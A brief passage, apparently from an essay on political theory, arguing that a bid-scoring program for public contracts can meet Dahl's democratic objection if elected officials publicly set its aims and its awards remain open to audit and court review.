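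Rost's argument is about systems far beyond human understanding, and a program that scores bids for school roofs needn't be one of them. A competent accountant could check its awards, and a losing firm could ask a court to review the criteria. Such a system can meet Dahl's objection in a fairly ordinary way, with elected people choosing the aims in public before they know who will bid, and the machine applying them. The machine then has much less authority than Plato gave the guardians, but politicians, who may have relatives to favor, still choose the aims.
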